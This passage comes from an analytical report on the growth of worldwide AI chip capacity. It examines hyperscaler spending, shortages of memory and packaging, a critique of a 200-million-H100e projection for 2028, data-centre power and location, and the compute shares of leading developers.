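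Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' cash flow from operations was growing by about 23% a year, more slowly than their capital spending, which would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending has since overtaken cash flow, exceeding it by $31.8 billion in the latest quarter, according to PYMNTS Intelligence. Alphabet and Meta reached that point earlier than Epoch's extrapolations for them, which pointed to 2027. Only Microsoft still covers its capital spending with cash from its operations.

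The others now depend more on lenders and shareholders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). AI companies, including Google, Meta and Oracle, have also sold or priced more than $300 billion in shares during the year, according to Understanding AI (2026). In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

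Demand gives the companies some reason to continue. Understanding AI cites an estimate that the industry's AI revenue reached a yearly rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. Analysts expect the five companies' capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, and Alphabet alone expects to spend more than $300 billion. But if investors became less willing to finance the gap, growth in capacity could slow even if factories could produce more chips.

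### Packaging, memory and processor dies

However much they spend, buyers can get only as many chips as factories can finish, and each chip needs three scarce inputs: processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. TSMC makes the dies, which do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, which holds the model's data and feeds it to the dies. TSMC then uses its version of advanced packaging, called CoWoS, to mount the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense, short wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot provide enough connections between them.

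In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. It concluded that packaging and memory, not dies, had held back AI chip production.

These shares alone do not establish the conclusion. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI, so AI chip designers would use most of the supply even if it were plentiful. The low share for dies is more informative. The same production lines also make chips for phones and PCs, so AI companies could get more dies by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories.

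Suppliers provide better evidence of scarcity. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out in May 2026. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

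Packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from around 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (midpoints of the ranges Epoch uses). As packaging became easier to get, memory became the main constraint, because new chips such as the B300 need so much of it.

The four designers' share of memory also jumped in early 2025, when new US export controls shut Chinese companies out of the market. Those companies had been stockpiling memory before the controls took effect, and their exit freed supply for American designers. The jump therefore had little to do with scarcity, and the shortage later in the year is better evidence that memory limits growth.

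Memory has become the largest cost in making a chip. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. More expensive memory can slow the growth of capacity per dollar and limit the number of chips.

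In a May analysis, Epoch expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and processor dies to become a more serious constraint. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and AI will take a larger share of that process's output.

Growth has been rapid in 2026 despite the shortages. Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips more than tripled in a year, and the company expected it to reach $21.7 billion in the following quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Worldwide sales of capacity in the first half of the year were about twice those of a year earlier. Scarce parts probably made growth slower than buyers wanted, but nobody has measured by how much.

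Chips are only one cause of delay. Microsoft spent almost $5 billion less than the $50 billion it had planned for the third quarter, because some of the companies it rents computing power from delivered capacity late.

### The projection of 200 million by 2028

In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues projected that the number of AI chips would rise from 20 million to 200 million by the end of 2028, doubling every nine months. Their article later gives the 200 million in H100 equivalents, so the projection is about computing power rather than the number of physical chips.

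Reaching 200 million in time would be very implausible if the figure counted physical chips. Companies sold fewer than 10 million AI chips in 2025 and would have to sell about 70 million a year.

The 20 million figure is harder to interpret because in late 2025 it matched both the number of chips sold and their capacity in H100e. By mid-2026, the capacity was already about 32 million H100e. The article appears to have combined a total from the end of 2025 with a growth rate applied from mid-2026, since doubling every nine months for 30 months multiplies a quantity by about ten.

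Starting from the correct total of 32 million H100e, a tenfold increase would give 320 million. Reaching only 200 million would take a 6.3-fold increase, or a doubling every 11 months. The article's nine-month doubling time does match the average from its figure of 2.4 million H100e in March 2024 to 200 million at the end of 2028. But growth was faster than that average in the first part of the period, so it could be slower from now on and still reach 200 million.

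The table shows what each target would require if sales grow at a steady rate from 6 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026. Costs start from about $13,600 per H100e, the average for chips sold in late 2025, and are in 2025 dollars.

| | 200 million H100e | 320 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of quarterly sales | 1.9-fold a year | 2.6-fold a year |
| Capacity sold in 2028 | 101 million H100e | 196 million H100e |
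| Chip spending in 2028, if capacity per dollar grows 40% a year | $0.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Chip spending in 2028, if it grows 20% a year | $0.9 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

Sales could reach 200 million even if they grew more slowly than in the latest year and more slowly than the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch has measured since 2024. With 40% gains in capacity per dollar, chip spending in 2028 would be three times its 2025 level. If chip spending were still equal to about 40% of hyperscalers' capital spending, as in 2025, those companies would have to spend roughly $1.5 trillion in 2028. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America's estimate for 2027 goes up to $1.16 trillion, so their spending would have to rise by about another quarter from there.

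The weakest assumption is the 40% gain in capacity per dollar. Capacity per dollar hardly improved in the first half of 2026, while buyers waited for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the gains average only 20%, reaching the same target would take about $900 billion of chips in 2028, whereas TechInsights expected only that the market would surpass $500 billion that year.

Supply would have to grow quickly too. If the average chip sold in 2028 counts as 5 to 8 H100e, 101 million H100e would be about 13 to 20 million chips, up to twice as many as in 2025. If each had as much memory as a B300, memory production for AI chips would have to grow roughly 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year from its late-2025 level, a rough estimate based on Nvidia's chip sales and its share of the memory supply. Micron estimates that the whole market for high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in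 2025, although some of that growth may reflect higher prices.

A total of 200 million H100e by the end of 2028 is therefore plausible, and may be too low if Rubin brings a large gain in capacity per dollar. A true tenfold rise from mid-2026 would be much harder to achieve. Sales would have to grow slightly faster than they have since 2024, and keep doing so for two and a half years, even though the largest buyers already spend more than their businesses bring in.

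## How chips sold become AI that is trained and used

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with a total capacity of about 20 million H100e. Perhaps 16 million H100e was running, and the five leading American AI developers used about 6 million of that. Both the running capacity and the capacity used for the most advanced AI can grow faster or slower than the capacity sold.

### Delivery and installation

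Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD record a sale once they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers rather than to a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that assembly and installation then take time. The cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late 2025. New designs can take longer. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200s for months, even after cloud companies had received them.

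Nobody has good data on the typical delay, so Epoch assumes it is between half a quarter and two quarters. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

Growth in running capacity depends on whether the delay between selling chips and running them changes. If the delay shrank from two quarters to one during 2025, running capacity rose from about 3.6 million to 16 million H100e, or 4.4-fold, while the capacity sold tripled. If the delay lengthened from one quarter to two, running capacity rose about 2.4-fold. Epoch's sales data don't show whether the delay changed.

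Epoch AI also points out that applying one typical delay to every chip can mislead. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and operators install the rest immediately. If the total capacity sold grows 3.3-fold a year, about 54% of it is running at any time. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give only 30%.

Epoch argues that a lasting backlog would eventually reduce sales, because buyers would stop ordering chips they couldn't install. A large, permanent stock of idle chips is therefore unlikely, though a temporary one is quite possible, since buyers may order early to secure scarce supply.

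### Years of service and retirement

People disagree about how long AI chips last. Epoch AI thinks many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. We can test whether leaving retirements out of the total matters with an extreme case in which, between September 2024 and September 2025, operators scrapped every chip sold before 2023. The table uses the January data, with and without the roughly 330,000 H100e of Nvidia chips from before 2022.

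| Case | September 2024 (H100e) | September 2025 (H100e) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold since 2022, none scrapped | 4.98 million | 16.54 million | 3.32-fold | 6.9 months |
| The same, with all 2022 chips scrapped | 4.98 million | 16.26 million | 3.27-fold | 7.0 months |
| Older Nvidia chips included, none scrapped | 5.31 million | 16.87 million | 3.18-fold | 7.2 months |
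| The same, with all chips from before 2023 scrapped | 5.31 million | 16.26 million | 3.06-fold | 7.4 months |

Even mass scrapping of chips in a single year lengthens the doubling time by only about a week, so Epoch is right that retirements hardly matter for this period.

A count that doesn't subtract retired chips would be badly wrong if growth slowed. At steady growth of 2.6-fold a year, chips over five years old are less than 1% of the total, but at a steady 1.3-fold they would be 27%.

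Operators currently have good reason to keep older chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which contains mostly Hopper chips, and part of Colossus 2. Rental prices for AI chips also rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch's power figures imply that a megawatt supports about 1.8 times as much computing capacity in GB200s as in H100s. An operator that cannot get more power may therefore replace working chips with newer ones, though it could sell the old ones.

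### What surveys of data centres find

Epoch AI's survey of data centres covered 26% of the world's capacity in March. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the survey's coverage at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites. On 3 December Epoch AI raised this estimate to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The survey's main evidence is cooling equipment, which is visible from above because AI chips produce so much heat. Epoch counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates how much heat they can remove and, from that, how much power the computers inside can use. At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it initially mistook the equipment for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.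 It now expects its estimates of a site's computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

The survey is not an independent check on the sales total. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from data on who owns which chips, and those data come from the sales estimates. The coverage percentages also depend on the sales total.

Still, the sites set a rough minimum for the capacity in operation. The survey found 46% of Epoch's figure for that capacity, so if Epoch's site estimates are right, the figure can be at most about 2.2 times too high. The comparison is loose, however. If all the uncertainty in the interval came from the worldwide total, that total could be about 40% lower or 50% higher than the central estimate.

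The missing capacity is probably spread over many places. Sites below 100 megawatts attract less attention, Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and the survey covers the United States better than other countries.

### Electric power

A 16 January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* compares the power capacity of the world's AI data centres with New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 29.6 gigawatts. The chips themselves account for about 11.8 gigawatts of this.

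Epoch calculated the 11.8 figure by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their maximum rated power. It then multiplied the result by 2.5 to include the servers' other components, networking, cooling and losses in distributing electricity. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, likewise says that less than half of a data centre's power reaches the chips.

The factor of 2.5 may be slightly high. In its survey of sites, Epoch usually multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include the other computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads. Multiplying 11.8 gigawatts by both factors gives 25 to 29 gigawatts.

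These figures are what the chips would need if they all ran at full power at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres consume, on average, 60–80% of their capacity. If about four-fifths of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were running, average consumption was roughly 14 to 19 gigawatts.

Power also grows more slowly than computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity quadrupled each year. A forecast that assumes electricity demand doubles as quickly as computing capacity would therefore be too high.

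### Owners and locations

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their share of the world's AI computing capacity from 63% in early 2024 to about 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter.

To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, then divides their share among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The five hyperscalers accounted for more than 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Their share of all AI chips is higher because Epoch assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. That share may not keep rising, since Nvidia's other customers increased their purchases faster than the hyperscalers did in the quarter to January 2026.

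Customs records help show where the chips are. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had earlier reported shares of 75% and 15%. That paper covered only the large facilities its researchers could identify, so the lower figure for China in the newer estimate is not good evidence that China's share has declined.

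A chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. Microsoft, for example, uses a data centre at Sines in Portugal whose chips belong to the cloud company Nscale, according to Epoch AI.

Smuggling changes where chips are without changing how many there are. If Nvidia sells a chip to a buyer in Malaysia and a smuggler later takes it to China, Epoch's total already includes it from the original sale. Adding smuggled chips to the sales total would count them twice.

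Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips to China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. The central estimate is about 3% of the world total but a large part of China's. At 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity, so its other chips must total less than 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world total. Adding the central estimate to these would raise China's share to at most about 11%, close to the figure from customs records.

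Trade statistics also point to smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### How much the leading developers use

In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. In September it published separate estimates for each of them:

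| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | share of Meta's chips |
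| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | chips at the Colossus sites |

The central estimates for 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. If chips take two quarters to install, only 12 million H100e were running, but Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, so the share would be about 47%. Epoch's conclusion holds in both cases, but only narrowly in the second.

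The estimate for OpenAI is among the strongest. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch converted to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud computing spending, gives 1.64 million H100e, only 6% less than the capacity-based estimate.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. A memo from OpenAI, its competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

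Epoch AI's figure for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies heavily on judgement. Epoch estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e, that 69% of this capacity was running, and that DeepMind's research and models used 46% of the running chips, which gives 1.58 million H100e. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but it hasn't disclosed DeepMind's share, which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

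Most of the world's capacity therefore does other work. Google and Meta use many chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Other chips run open-weight models (models that anyone can download), generate images and video, or serve smaller AI companies and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics. Epoch has no full breakdown of these uses.

The leading developers' share is rising, however. Their combined capacity grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's running capacity grew about 3.3-fold if the delay stayed at one quarter. On that assumption, their share rose from about 30% to 38%. The worldwide total therefore understates how quickly their computing power grew.

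Chips can also change users without any new sales. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 280,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had been using. That is almost a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but the rental added nothing to the world total.

### Larger models

When Epoch published the seven-month estimate, it said the growth enables larger models and wider consumer use. More chips do make both possible, but the link between chip supply and model size is weaker than this suggests.

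Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles about every five months and grows 125-fold in three years, while global computing capacity, growing 3.3-fold a year, grows 36-fold. Training computation can grow faster than global capacity for a while because a developer can acquire a larger share of the chips, devote more of them to one model, or train for longer.

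There has been plenty of room for this. The time a training run takes is:

time = total operations ÷ (H100e × operations per second of one H100 × fraction of peak speed achieved)

The largest training run known to Epoch, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If chips reach 30% of their peak speed (2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100e), the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could have matched this in about 15 hours. OpenAI's chips alone would have needed less than six days. These times ignore the difficulty of coordinating so many chips, but they show that the size of any one model was limited by how many chips its developer could obtain, connect and spare from other uses, not by the world's supply.

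AI developers use most of their chips for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between inference and research and development. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models that the companies never released.

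### Better algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. This is a reason not to treat computing capacity as a measure of progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were among the world's most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

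That is less than a fifth of the figure for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If training computation had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2026 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 25 times as many as most of these Claude models used. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high. If estimates for other companies that don't publish their figures are also too high, actual growth in recent years may have been slower than fivefold a year.

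Anthropic knows how much computation it used, so Kaplan's figures deserve more weight than outside estimates. But his figures cover only one company, which may have been unusually efficient.

Other evidence also suggests that progress depends on more than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Growth in chip sales, by contrast, slowed after 2023.

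Chips are still important. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs, and researchers find better algorithms partly by running those experiments. A larger stock of chips can therefore speed up progress even if the final models don't get larger. No one has measured how many improvements a given number of extra chips produces, so the size of this effect is unknown.

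### Wider use

ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about 1 billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. That growth required many more chips, though ordinary conversations need relatively few of them. A 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. If a billion people each sent ten such messages a day, they would use 6 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of 0.25 gigawatts. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

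Worldwide computing capacity also grew more than 30-fold between mid-2023 and mid-2026, even counting Nvidia's older chips. The number of ChatGPT users grew more slowly, so much of the new capacity must have gone to more demanding work. AI agents read longer inputs, reason more and write longer outputs than chatbots, so one person using an agent can need far more computing power than one person chatting.

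Use of AI also drives chip purchases. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it rent more capacity. The rise in rental prices suggests that demand was growing even faster than supply. More chips do enable wider use, as Epoch says, but growth in total computing capacity doesn't show whether the number of users or the work done for each one has increased.

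### When the total becomes a limit

Total capacity is a reasonable measure of how much AI work the world can do at once, but not of the size of the best model or how quickly models are improving. It will become a better measure of the leading developers' resources as they use a larger share of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of running capacity at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's capacity triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's capacity grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, their share doubles in 1.6 years and reaches 80% in just over three years.

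At that point their computing power could no longer grow much faster than the total. To keep quadrupling it, they would need the whole industry to increase chip production at a similar rate. Epoch estimates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.
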